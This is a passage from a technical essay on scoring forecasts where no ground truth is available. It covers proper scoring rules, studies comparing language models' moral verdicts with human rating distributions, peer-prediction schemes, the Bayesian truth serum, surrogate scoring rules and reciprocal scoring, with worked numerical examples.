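A full census would remove the sampling error but not the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that 90% of people condemn the act and a 40% chance that only 10% do. Her probability that a random person condemns it is then 0.58. If the penalty is the absolute difference between her report and the true share, she expects a penalty of 0.384 for reporting 0.58 and only 0.320 for reporting 0.90. This would be acceptable if the organiser had asked for the median share, but readers who took 0.90 as the probability that a random person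 condemns the act would be badly misled.

A distance is also hard to interpret without a point of comparison. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to speeches, using half the Manhattan distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A group of models was 0.49 from the human labels, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of the human annotators. A forecaster who knew the true shares could get below 0.45, because the forecast would not have the sampling error that a second group of people adds.

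### The Learning With Disagreements contest

Researchers have run three public contests on predicting human disagreement, called Learning With Disagreements. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the paper on the second contest, calls training on combined labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks. The first two contests scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule.

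The 2025 contest changed this. Leonardelli and colleagues used the Manhattan distance for the irony and inference datasets, and the Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, which have graded ratings. They cite a 2024 study in which Rizzi and colleagues found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit two-answer questions better.

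Under cross-entropy, a forecast that perfectly matches a 50–50 split gets a penalty of 0.69, while one that perfectly matches a unanimous group gets zero. An organiser can fix this and keep the score proper by subtracting the histogram's entropy or by using squared distance. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both Manhattan distance and squared distance, which differ only in whether they take the absolute value of each gap or square it. Ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't work, because taking the square root restores the reward for certainty.

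The change mattered because the datasets have few raters. The irony dataset has about five for each of its 18,778 social media exchanges. If 12% of people would find a reply ironic, a team that knew this would do best to report zero. In the paraphrase dataset, four annotators compared "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5 and answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. With so few ratings, a team's score on an item depends heavily on which four people happened to answer. The organisers later released the test answers, so the teams can rescore their own forecasts with a proper score.

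A score can give credit for near misses without using the Wasserstein distance. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses that distance because the Jensen–Shannon measure ignores the order of the four urgency levels. When neighbouring grades are one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute gaps between cumulative shares. Squaring each gap before adding gives the RPS, which also respects the order and is proper.

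In the 2025 contest's second task, teams predicted how each named annotator would label an item. This goes further than predicting the distribution of judgements, since the same 50–50 split on every question could come from different people taking each side.

### Matching the spread of human ratings

*Human-Residual Steering* introduces a method of the same name that adjusts a language model that rates texts, so that its probabilities follow the spread of human ratings. The method adds a small learned correction to the model's internal signals and leaves its weights unchanged. For ordered scales, Lyu and colleagues train the correction with the RPS averaged over individual ratings, the proper method described above. For unordered answers, they use cross-entropy.

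They tested it with four language models on 14 benchmarks, including ChaosNLI, Scruples and several sets of ratings for summaries and chatbot replies. On the main model, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human histograms fell from 0.565 to 0.352, compared with 0.377 for the best competing method that only adjusted the model's final probabilities. On Scruples, the distance fell from 0.683 to 0.348, compared with 0.375 for the best competing method of that kind.

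This headline measure is doubtful because most of the benchmarks have only about three raters per item. On two of them, about 85% of all ratings are a 5. If that were also the true share on a particular item, and the other ratings were treated as one answer, a forecaster who honestly reported 85% would expect a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.22 with three raters (lower is better). One who claimed to be certain of a 5 would expect 0.15.

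Lyu and colleagues also report proper scores against individual ratings. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the method scores better than every competing method that only adjusts the final probabilities, and the margin is statistically significant on 8 of those 12.

Their comparison of training methods is less secure. On the ordered scales, they trained the correction with cross-entropy as well as the RPS to see whether using the order helps. Training with the RPS won 39 of 42 comparisons across the four models when judged by Jensen–Shannon distance. On the main model, it won 8 of 11 when judged by the RPS against individual ratings, with an average advantage of only 0.002. The RPS result deserves more weight here because the RPS is a proper score, and by that measure training with the order hardly helped. ChaosNLI has 100 raters, but it can't be used to settle the question because its answers have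 no order.

### Moral verdicts from an online forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied the second view to everyday morality. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in neutral terms, and the researchers dropped any that the model still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma.

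They then asked each language model for as many verdicts as people had given, and took the absolute difference between the share of people's verdicts that were "acceptable" and the share of the model's. If 60% of commenters found an act acceptable and 95% of the model's verdicts were "acceptable", the difference was 0.35.

The models matched people's judgements most closely where people agreed. The average difference across all dilemmas was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for a council that drew its verdicts from ten models. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council, because even the best models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

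Absolute difference isn't a proper scoring rule, but with 32 raters the best report lies within about three percentage points of the true share, so this can't explain gaps of 30 points. A bigger question is whether the models' verdicts should count as reports of the split, since nobody asked the models how the commenters would divide. A person who knew the forum was split 50–50 but had a firm opinion of her own would give the same verdict 32 times and do badly. The experiment measures how varied a model's verdicts are, so a model could fail it even if it could forecast the split well.

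Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving the model a different set of values before each verdict, such as honesty or autonomy, in proportion to how often people had cited them on similar topics. The average difference fell from 22 points to 8. On the divided dilemmas, they report that it fell from 31 points to 5. This is surprisingly low, because even if a model were equally likely to give either verdict, its split over 32 answers would differ from 50% by an average of 7 points by chance. Either those dilemmas had about twice as many verdicts as the average, or the method balanced the model's answers more evenly than independent draws would.

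### Whose judgements count

The forum has more than 22 million subscribers, but Russo and colleagues point out that its membership leans towards people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing private matters in public. Only those who chose to comment gave verdicts. A forecast can match the spread of their verdicts perfectly and still be far off for the population of their country.

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 language models how acceptable various behaviours are in particular countries and compared the answers with international surveys. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, which gives a sense of the possible error in the models' answers. The researchers used each country's average answer, which can be the same for a country of moderates and a divided one. They also counted refusals and "don't know"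 as neutral, although people who decline to answer may hold strong views.

An organiser can partly correct for this by weighting the penalties. If half of the population is under 40 but 80% of the raters are, she can weight each younger rater's penalty by 0.625 and each older rater's by 2.5. The weighted average is proper for the population she named if she fixes the weights without looking at the reports and the raters in each age group are typical of that group.

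The organiser still has to choose which population to name, because no weighting can determine that. For the lie, it might be the friends of the person who told it, the citizens of a country, or people who have thought about the case for an hour. Each population has its own judgement distribution, and a proper score will reward an honest forecast of any of them. The choice of population can therefore settle as much as a judge's ruling would, although supporters of the second view sometimes present it as a way to avoid taking sides. The organiser can at least state her choice in the question, and she can ask for separate forecasts for several populations.

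### When the forecast is of a prejudice

Suppose 30% of a town's residents think it acceptable to refuse to rent a flat to a foreigner. A forecaster who reports 0.3 gets the best expected score, and one who reports 0 because the refusal is wrong does worse. Some people find it perverse to reward the first forecaster more than the second.

The score is right if the question is what the residents think. A lawyer or a campaigner against discrimination needs to know how the residents' judgements are spread, and a forecaster who adjusts her forecast towards her own moral views makes it useless to them. She can predict the prejudice without endorsing it. Whether the residents could all be wrong is a separate question that depends on whether there is a moral truth beyond their judgements.

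Matching people's verdicts also doesn't show that a forecaster has grasped their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to seven language models and to human annotators, three per case. The best models matched the majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases. For one group of cases, the researchers also compared the principles that people and models cited, such as harm or promise-keeping. They measured overlap as the number of principles both cited divided by the number either cited. It was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, a modest gap given how much people differed among themselves. But the leading models overlapped with each other at 0.69, so their reasons were much more uniform than people's. A system that reaches the same verdicts as people for different reasons may disagree with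 them on cases unlike those it was tested on. Machidon and colleagues use the majority verdict as a practical point of comparison and say explicitly that it isn't moral ground truth.

The worry about prejudice becomes serious when someone uses a forecast as advice. A developer might train a system to reproduce a population's verdicts and then let it answer moral questions by sampling from them. Russo and colleagues concede that users often receive only one reply, so they would never see the spread the system had learned. In the town above, a system with a perfect score would tell three landlords in ten that they may turn the foreigner away. If it instead reported that 30% of residents would approve, it would inform the landlords about the town without giving them permission.

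## The view that answers can be scored against other people's answers

The second view is that we can score forecasts against people's ratings. This requires raters to say what they think. Some may click at random or give the verdict they expect the organiser to approve of, and the organiser cannot check whether a rater sincerely thinks that a lie was wrong.

Supporters of the third view, peer prediction, try to pay people for their sincere judgements anyway. Their schemes work because one person's opinion of a case is usually evidence of what others will think of it. An organiser can therefore treat each answer as a forecast of somebody else's answer, and score that forecast.

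### An answer as a forecast of another answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a scheme for scoring reviews of products, papers and grant proposals against other people's reviews. The same scheme works for jurors who judge whether a statement is a lie.

Suppose two jurors read about the lie separately. Before reading, they think it equally likely to be wrong or not wrong, and each juror's impression is right 80% of the time. A juror who gets the impression "wrong" should expect her peer to get the same impression with probability

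0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

She never has to state this number. She only answers "wrong" or "not wrong", and the organiser works out the forecast that her answer implies. "Wrong" implies a 68% chance that her peer will say "wrong", and "not wrong" implies a 32% chance. The organiser then applies the logarithmic score to that forecast, using the peer's actual answer as the outcome. If the peer is honest, a juror who thinks the lie was wrong expects these penalties:

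- if she says "wrong", −0.68 ln 0.68 − 0.32 ln 0.32 = 0.627
- if she says "not wrong", −0.68 ln 0.32 − 0.32 ln 0.68 = 0.898

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by being the only one to answer dishonestly. This guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary proper score, because it holds only if the juror expects her peer to be honest too.

In this example the organiser could simply have paid the jurors for agreeing, since an honest answer is also the one more likely to match. Paying for agreement fails when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so if the organiser pays for matches, she should claim to be satisfied.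 Peer prediction instead scores a complaint as a 54% forecast that the next buyer will be satisfied, and praise as a 71% forecast. Her expected penalty is then lower for complaining (0.69) than for false praise (0.75).

Paying for matches also discourages people from revealing what few others know. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes someone who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that her partner will recognise it, she should just say "lynx".

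Peer prediction can also reward jurors for effort. If her peer is honest, a juror who says "wrong" without reading the case expects a penalty of 0.763, compared with 0.627 if she reads it and answers honestly. At $100 a point, reading the case saves her about $14 on average, and the organiser can raise the rate if that isn't enough. With at least three jurors, the payments needn't cost the organiser anything overall, because the organiser can pay each juror's penalty to another juror whose answer didn't affect it.

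The example assumes that the lie really is wrong or not wrong, but the payments are based only on the 68% chance of agreement. They would be the same if the two possibilities were instead that most people would condemn the lie and that most wouldn't. The scheme therefore suits people who doubt that there is any moral truth, but for the same reason it can't show that an honest answer is correct.

The organiser has to know what each answer implies about the peer's answer, and the jurors' beliefs have to match the organiser's calculation. Suppose one juror thought before reading that 90% of such lies are wrong, and then gets the impression that this one isn't. She still thinks there is a 62% chance that her peer will say "wrong". She therefore expects a penalty of 0.850 for answering honestly and 0.676 for saying "wrong", so she should hide her impression.

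### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose both jurors decide to say "wrong" every time without reading anything. Each answer implies a 68% forecast that always comes true, so each juror's penalty is −ln 0.68 = 0.386, well below the 0.627 each expects if both are honest. Neither wants to depart from the plan alone, because saying "not wrong" would raise her penalty to 1.139.

Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the answers no longer depend on what anyone thinks of the case. With two jurors, two possible answers and one question, no choice of payments can prevent it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) credits this result to Jurca and Faltings.

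For honesty to be the best strategy, "wrong" must be the better answer for a juror who got that impression and the worse answer for a juror who got the opposite one. These two jurors differ only in how likely they think their peer is to say "wrong". So "wrong" has to pay more than "not wrong" when the peer says "wrong", and less when the peer says "not wrong". Whatever the peer says, a match pays more than a mismatch. Honest jurors sometimes mismatch, so they could earn more by all always giving whichever answer has the larger payment for a match.

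For larger groups, *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modified scheme that rewards the honest equilibrium strictly more than any other, but the organiser must still fully know the jurors' common prior, the probabilities they all start from.

### Subtracting the agreement that costs nothing

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh gave a simpler fix. The organiser asks the jurors about several cases and pays them only for how much more often their answers match on the same case than on different cases.

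Suppose two jurors each judge cases A, B and C. A juror gets 1 if her answer on A matches her peer's answer on A. She loses 1 if her answer on B matches her peer's answer on C. Honest jurors agree on A 68% of the time. B and C are unrelated lies, so honest answers to them match half the time, and the expected payment is

0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

If both jurors always say "wrong", they match on A, but they also match across B and C, so they get 1 − 1 = 0. Jurors who toss a coin for each answer also get 0 on average. Two jurors who both said the opposite of what they thought would get 0.18, the same as honest jurors, but they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it.

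Two jurors and three cases are enough, provided the jurors don't know which case the organiser will use for which purpose and the cases look alike before they are read. If the titles showed that A was a murder and B and C were white lies, jurors could agree on A and differ on the others without reading any of them. The payment for a single round is mostly luck, since it is always 1, 0 or −1. Over 100 separate rounds, luck typically moves an honest juror's average by about 0.07 in either direction.

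### Neighbouring grades

On a graded scale, this payment can reward jurors for giving less precise answers. Suppose two jurors rate lies from 1 to 4 and each uses every grade a quarter of the time. On the same lie, they give the same grade 48% of the time. Another 32% of the time, they give different grades from the same half of the scale (1 and 2, or 3 and 4). If both answer honestly, each expects a payment of 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23.

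They could instead agree to say 1 whenever they think 1 or 2, and 4 whenever they think 3 or 4. They would then match on 80% of shared lies and 50% of unrelated ones, which pays 0.30. The organiser would get half as much information and pay more for it.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that honesty earns the highest score if having one impression makes a peer less likely to give each of the other answers. This condition is plausible when people say whether an animal in a photo swims, flies or walks. It is much less plausible for grades, because a juror who thinks the right grade is 2 has reason to expect more 1s from others. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other's work, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

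Their own scheme, correlated agreement, pays for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would produce. In the four-grade example, it pays whenever both jurors choose from the same half of the scale. Honest jurors expect 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so they no longer gain by merging grades. The organiser needs to know only which pairs occur together more often than chance, and she can estimate this from the answers if there are enough cases.

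A juror who thinks 2 still loses nothing by saying 1, because in this example the two grades go together with exactly the same answers. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the condition for honesty to be strictly best when the peer is honest, which is that no two answers go together with exactly the same set of answers. A five-point scale meets this condition if each grade goes together only with itself and its immediate neighbours.

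The peer truth serum, which Radanovic and colleagues published in 2016, divides by popularity instead of subtracting, so a match on a rare answer pays more than a match on a common one. If a quarter of all answers are a 2, a match on 2 pays 1 / 0.25 = 4. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the method as a generalisation of paying for plain agreement. The table gives the expected payments in the four-grade example. In its last column, half of the descriptions run past a page, and the jurors ignore the lie and say 1 for those and 4 for the rest.

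| Payment rule | Honest | Merge grades | Always say 1 | Go by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-case minus cross-case agreement | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Match divided by popularity | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1 | 2.00 |

Dividing by popularity does best against merged grades, although the organiser needs many answers to measure popularity well. But jurors who base their answers on length score higher than honest ones under all three rules, because they agree perfectly on each case and their answers still vary from case to case. The proofs don't cover this because they assume that a juror's only information is her impression of the case. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to check a random fraction of answers against the truth. For a disputed moral question, that would mean appointing a judge, as under the first view.

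### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a scheme that needs only one question and doesn't require the organiser to know the common prior. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Her payment, where higher is better, is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here k is the answer she gave, x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, and yⱼ is the share she predicted would give that answer. The term ȳⱼ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for answer j, which is the average taken on a logarithmic scale.

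The sum on the right is the score for her prediction. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used under the second view, so its maximum is zero, when the prediction is exact, and she does best by predicting the shares she expects.

The first term is the score for her own answer, and it is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of people will say the lie was permissible and 80% will say it was wrong, but the actual split is 30% and 70%. The first term is then ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.405 for "permissible" and ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.134 for "wrong". Everyone also gets −0.028 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority answer scores higher because more people gave it than predicted.

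Someone deciding what to answer doesn't yet know which answer will turn out to be surprisingly common, but Prelec argues that she should expect it to be her own. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 10% or 30% of people find the lie permissible. A person who finds it permissible treats her opinion as a sample of one, so she raises the probability that the share is 30% to 0.75 and expects a share of 25%. A person who thinks the lie was wrong lowers that probability to 0.44 and expects a share of about 19%. Each of them therefore thinks that people who disagree with her will underestimate how common her view is.

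If everyone else is honest, the first term has these expected values:

| What she thinks | If she says "permissible" | If she says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 0.123 | −0.066 |
| Wrong | −0.202 | 0.007 |

Someone who finds the lie permissible still does best to say so, even though she is certain that she is in the minority. A payment for agreement would have given her a reason to report the majority's answer instead.

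In a large group, the payments add up to zero, so the organiser doesn't need a budget unless she adds a participation fee. For the same reason, a group whose members all agree on an answer beforehand earns the same on average as an honest group.

*“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) explains that the total payment also ranks people. If everyone is honest, each person's total is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual shares, plus an amount that is the same for everyone. If the share in the example turns out to be 30%, people who said "permissible" had given that result a probability of 0.75 and the others 0.44, so the first group's totals are higher by 0.54. For a factual question, the same comparison leads to the method of picking "surprisingly popular" answers, tested in a later section. For a moral question, it identifies the people who best predicted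 the group's opinions, who may not be the people who best judge the case.

### What the truth serum assumes

Prelec's proof is for an infinitely large group, and the scheme can fail badly in a small one. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people who each had a good or bad experience. All three start out believing there is a 70% chance that good experiences are common (80% of people have one) and a 30% chance that they are rare (10% of people have one). Someone who had a good experience expects a total payment of −0.450 for saying so and 0.298 for claiming a bad one.

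With three people, the formula measures the share of good experiences from one other person's answer, with a correction that keeps the share away from zero, so the share can only be one third or two thirds. If that person had a good experience too, she will have predicted 76%, so "good" looks less common than predicted even though the only answer counted was "good". How large the group has to be for the formula to work depends on the common prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

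The common prior is a strong assumption. Lehmann points out that people in publicly available data often have very different priors, and that no study of the truth serum has reported checking them, although this would be easy to do with the answers and predictions.

The scheme also needs people to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, and many wouldn't, particularly on moral questions. Suppose someone finds the lie permissible because of an unusual upbringing, and so thinks her view isn't evidence about her neighbours' views. She still gives the 10% and 30% possibilities equal chances. The first term of her payment then has an expected value of −0.137 if she answers honestly and −0.007 if she says "wrong". The truth serum therefore gives her a reason to answer dishonestly, although it rewards honesty from people in the minority who think their view is more common than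 others realise.

Impressions must also be independent of one another once we know how opinion is divided. Goel, Reeves and Pennock make a similar assumption for a different scheme in *Collective Revelation*, and call it by far their most stringent. In their example, Alice and Bob each see two of three coin tosses. If both report one head and one tail, nobody can tell whether there were two heads or two tails in all, because they may have seen the same coin. Jurors who have all read the same newspaper column are in a similar position. A juror who found the column unconvincing, but expects her peers to repeat it, may do better by repeating it too.

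As with any proper score, the proof also leaves out other motives, such as embarrassment at calling the lie permissible. A later section covers the evidence on whether the truth serum makes people more honest.

### Smaller groups and more kinds of answers

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with three or more people. Each person still gives an answer and a prediction. To pay the first person for her answer, the organiser takes the second person's prediction of the share of yeses and moves it up if the first person said yes, or down by the same amount if she said no. The organiser then uses the Brier score to score the result as a forecast of the third person's answer.

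Suppose the first person could see the second person's answer. Her belief about the third person would then be higher than the second person's prediction if her own impression was yes, and lower if it was no. Under the Brier score, the forecast closest to her belief always has the lowest expected penalty, so she wants the organiser to move the prediction in the direction of her true impression. This doesn't always hold for the logarithmic score. In the three-person example where Prelec's formula failed, someone who had a good experience now expects a score of 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a false one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

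Witkowski and Parkes also found a way to do without a common prior. The organiser asks each person to predict other people's answers twice, before and after she forms her own impression, and the direction her prediction moves reveals that impression. This could work for jurors who haven't read the case yet, but not for an opinion poll, since people already have their opinions before they are polled.

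Radanovic and Faltings extended the small-group version to questions with more than two answers in 2013, and to continuous answers in 2014. Prelec describes one feature of these later schemes as a penalty on people who give the same answer but make different predictions. In the 10% or 30% example, someone who finds the lie permissible predicts that 25% of people will find it permissible. If she answers "wrong" but keeps that prediction, it will differ from the 19% predicted by people who really think the lie is wrong. She could avoid the penalty by changing her prediction too, but then she would expect to be paid less for its accuracy. The penalty could also fall on honest people who start from different priors.

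Other designers have tried to remove the prediction question, because many people find it hard to state probabilities. In a Bayesian market, each person either buys or sells an asset that pays $1 multiplied by the share of people who buy. If the organiser sets the price at 20 cents in the same example, people who find the lie permissible expect the asset to pay 25 cents and buy it, while the others expect 19 cents and sell. The method works only for questions with two answers, and the price has to fall between the two groups' expectations.

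Choice-matching replaces the prediction with a second question whose answers the organiser can check. Each person's payment depends on her own accuracy on that question and on the average accuracy of those who gave the same answer as her to the first question. If she expects people who share her view to answer the second question much as she does, she has a reason to answer the first truthfully. A suitable second question can be hard to find. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with how much they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought the two rose together, and 25% thought one fell as the other rose.

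### Paying one answer for helping to predict another

Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) assign three people the roles of source, target and expert. The source and the target each answer the question without knowing which role they have. The expert predicts the target's answer, then sees the source's answer and makes a second prediction. The organiser scores both predictions with a proper scoring rule, pays the source according to the second prediction's score, and pays the target nothing. Lehmann considers the scheme intuitive.

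If the jurors' impressions are right 80% of the time and the expert has read the case too, her first prediction has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.627, the same as in the original two-juror example. Her second prediction has an expected penalty of 0.593 if the source is honest, and 0.746 if the source lies and the expert believes the lie. The source therefore does best by telling the truth, and so does the target, because she doesn't know whether she is the source.

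The organiser doesn't need to know the common prior, because the expert works out what the source's answer implies. The organiser can also subtract the penalty on the expert's first prediction, which the source can't influence, so that the source is rewarded only for improving the prediction. If everyone always says "wrong", the expert's first prediction is already perfect, and the source earns nothing. Lehmann reports that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward in this scheme.

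The source's payment still depends on whether her answer helps predict what somebody else will say. Suppose she notices a detail that makes the lie permissible, and she is sure the target will miss it. An honest "not wrong" would lead the expert to expect the same answer from the target, so the source would do better to say "wrong". Like the other schemes in this family, this one works best when people's impressions differ by chance and worst when one person has seen something the others haven't.

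## The view that other forecasts can stand in for the outcome

On the fourth view, an organiser can score a forecast against other people's forecasts of the same fact when nobody will observe that fact in time, or ever. She may want probabilities for how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, for example, or for whether the friend would have come to harm if the liar had told the truth.

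Waiting for the outcome can distort a forecast as well as delay its score. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If her bonus is paid after the quarter, her score matters to her only if the firm survives, because a bankrupt firm can't pay bonuses. She therefore does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Forecasts of global catastrophes have the same problem. A bonus based on colleagues' forecasts could be paid this week, before the outcome is known.

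Other people's forecasts can be wrong, so designers have tried correcting for the errors, choosing better forecasters, and giving the forecaster who serves as the reference more information.

### Correcting a reference answer for its errors

Suppose the organiser asks someone whether the friend would have come to harm, and this person is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. When a judge made mistakes at the same rate, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 did best by reporting 0.62. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adjust the penalties so that the forecaster does best by reporting 0.7.

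If she reports 0.7, her Brier penalty should be 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The organiser sees only the reference answer, so she needs one penalty, a, for when it is "true" and another, b, for when it is "false". They have to average out correctly in both cases:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.09 (if the claim is true)

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.49 (if the claim is false)

The solution is a = −0.043 and b = 0.623. When the claim is true, the forecaster gets penalty a 80% of the time and penalty b 20% of the time, for an average of 0.09.

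In general, let e₁ be the chance that the reference answer is wrong about a true claim, and e₀ the chance that it is wrong about a false one. If S₁ and S₀ are the penalties she would get for a true and a false claim, the corrected penalties are

a = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

b = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

These equations hold for every report, so her expected penalty is the same as if the organiser knew the truth. With a belief of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.210 if she reports 0.7 and 0.216 if she reports 0.62. The same correction works for the logarithmic score and other proper scores, as long as the penalties are finite.

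The penalty can be negative because, with these error rates, the correction counts a reference answer of "true" as 1.33 instead of 1, and "false" as −0.33 instead of 0. These values average exactly 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones.

The correction makes individual scores depend more on luck. On a true claim, the reference answer's errors typically move the corrected penalty for a report of 0.7 by about 0.27 in either direction. If the reference were wrong 40% of the time, the penalty would be −0.71 when the reference was right and 1.29 when it was wrong, and would typically move by 0.98. The organiser would then need more than 13 times as many questions to average out the variation equally well. If the reference is wrong half the time, the formula divides by zero.

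The method also requires the reference answer's errors to be independent of what the forecaster knows, given whether the claim is true. Suppose she believes the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, but has heard that a false rumour has reached the person giving the reference answer. She therefore expects that person to answer "true" with probability only 0.3. The correction still assumes the usual 20% error rate, so she maximises her expected score by reporting 0.17 instead of 0.7.

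For questions with several answers, the organiser solves one equation for each answer that could be true. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the reference is right half the time and gives each wrong answer a quarter of the time. The corrected penalty is then three times the penalty for the reference answer, minus the penalties for the other two.

### Estimating the error rates without the truth

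An organiser who can't check any answers doesn't know how often the reference is wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that error rate from forecasts on many similar questions. For each question, the organiser picks another forecaster at random and draws a reference answer using her probability, so if she reported 0.7, the answer comes out "true" 70% of the time.

Suppose 70% of the claims are true, and that reference answers made in this way are "true" for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The organiser knows none of these three numbers, but she can count how often the answers from one, two or three different forecasters all come out "true":

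- one forecaster: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- two forecasters: 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46
- three forecasters: 0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.3608

If the answers were independent, two would both be "true" only 38% of the time (0.62²). The method attributes the extra agreement to the truth, which influences both forecasters.

She has three equations for three unknowns. Call the two rates x and y. A little algebra gives

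x + y = (0.3608 − 0.62 × 0.46) / (0.46 − 0.62²) = 1

xy = (0.62 × 0.3608 − 0.46²) / (0.46 − 0.62²) = 0.16,

so the rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Counting agreement among four or more forecasters adds no information, because those figures follow from the first three.

She can't work out from the equations which rate belongs to the true claims. She would see the same three figures if only 30% of the claims were true and the forecasters answered "true" for 20% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. She therefore has to know beforehand whether more than half of the claims are true, and the method fails if exactly half are. Liu and colleagues say this is usually easy to know, for example when people forecast which of a journal's studies will replicate. This would be much harder to know for claims about what would have happened if various people hadn't lied.

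For a five-point scale, she would have to estimate 24 unknowns, and the equations would have 120 solutions, one for each way of matching the labels to the grades. To pick the right one, she would have to know the order of the five grades from most to least common.

In return, forecasters get a stronger reason to be honest than peer prediction usually gives them. A forecaster does best by being honest even if the others are not, provided that each of them treats every question the same way. If they all exaggerate, the estimated error rates reflect this. If they all say "true" every time, their reports carry no information and the organiser pays nobody.

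The proof is for unlimited numbers of questions and forecasters. With large finite numbers, the method still works if the organiser accepts only rounded probabilities, such as whole percentages, so that a small estimation error can't make a neighbouring report look better. Each question needs at least three reports, but nobody has to answer many questions. Liu and Chen (2018), describing an earlier version of the method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, say that two questions per person can be enough if there are many people.

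The estimates depend on the truth being the only reason forecasters agree. Liu and colleagues accept that their method can also work where there is no objective answer, as when people judge whether an essay is well written, but only if a single hidden quality explains all the agreement. If forecasters agree because they have all read the same newspaper column, for example, the equations measure their errors against the column instead of the truth.

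### Forecasting another group's forecasts

Some of the most useful questions are about the effects of policies. Suppose officials ask how many people will die in a pandemic if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster may think that masks save lives but that governments mostly require them when a pandemic is severe. She could then honestly forecast more deaths with the mandate than without it, and officials might conclude that masks increase deaths.

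In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for the number of deaths as things stand and the number if a mandate began immediately. The difference estimates the mandate's effect. Nobody can ever check this difference, because we can't observe deaths both with and without an immediate mandate.

One proposal is to divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Predictions with smaller squared errors earn larger prizes. The method requires no statistical correction and can be used with a single question.

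The case for this view rests on the game theory idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post, describes the most accurate answer as the Schelling point if all the groups expect one another to aim for accuracy.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too. This assumes that everyone who does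 the modelling arrives at 500 million, which is optimistic for a question this hard.

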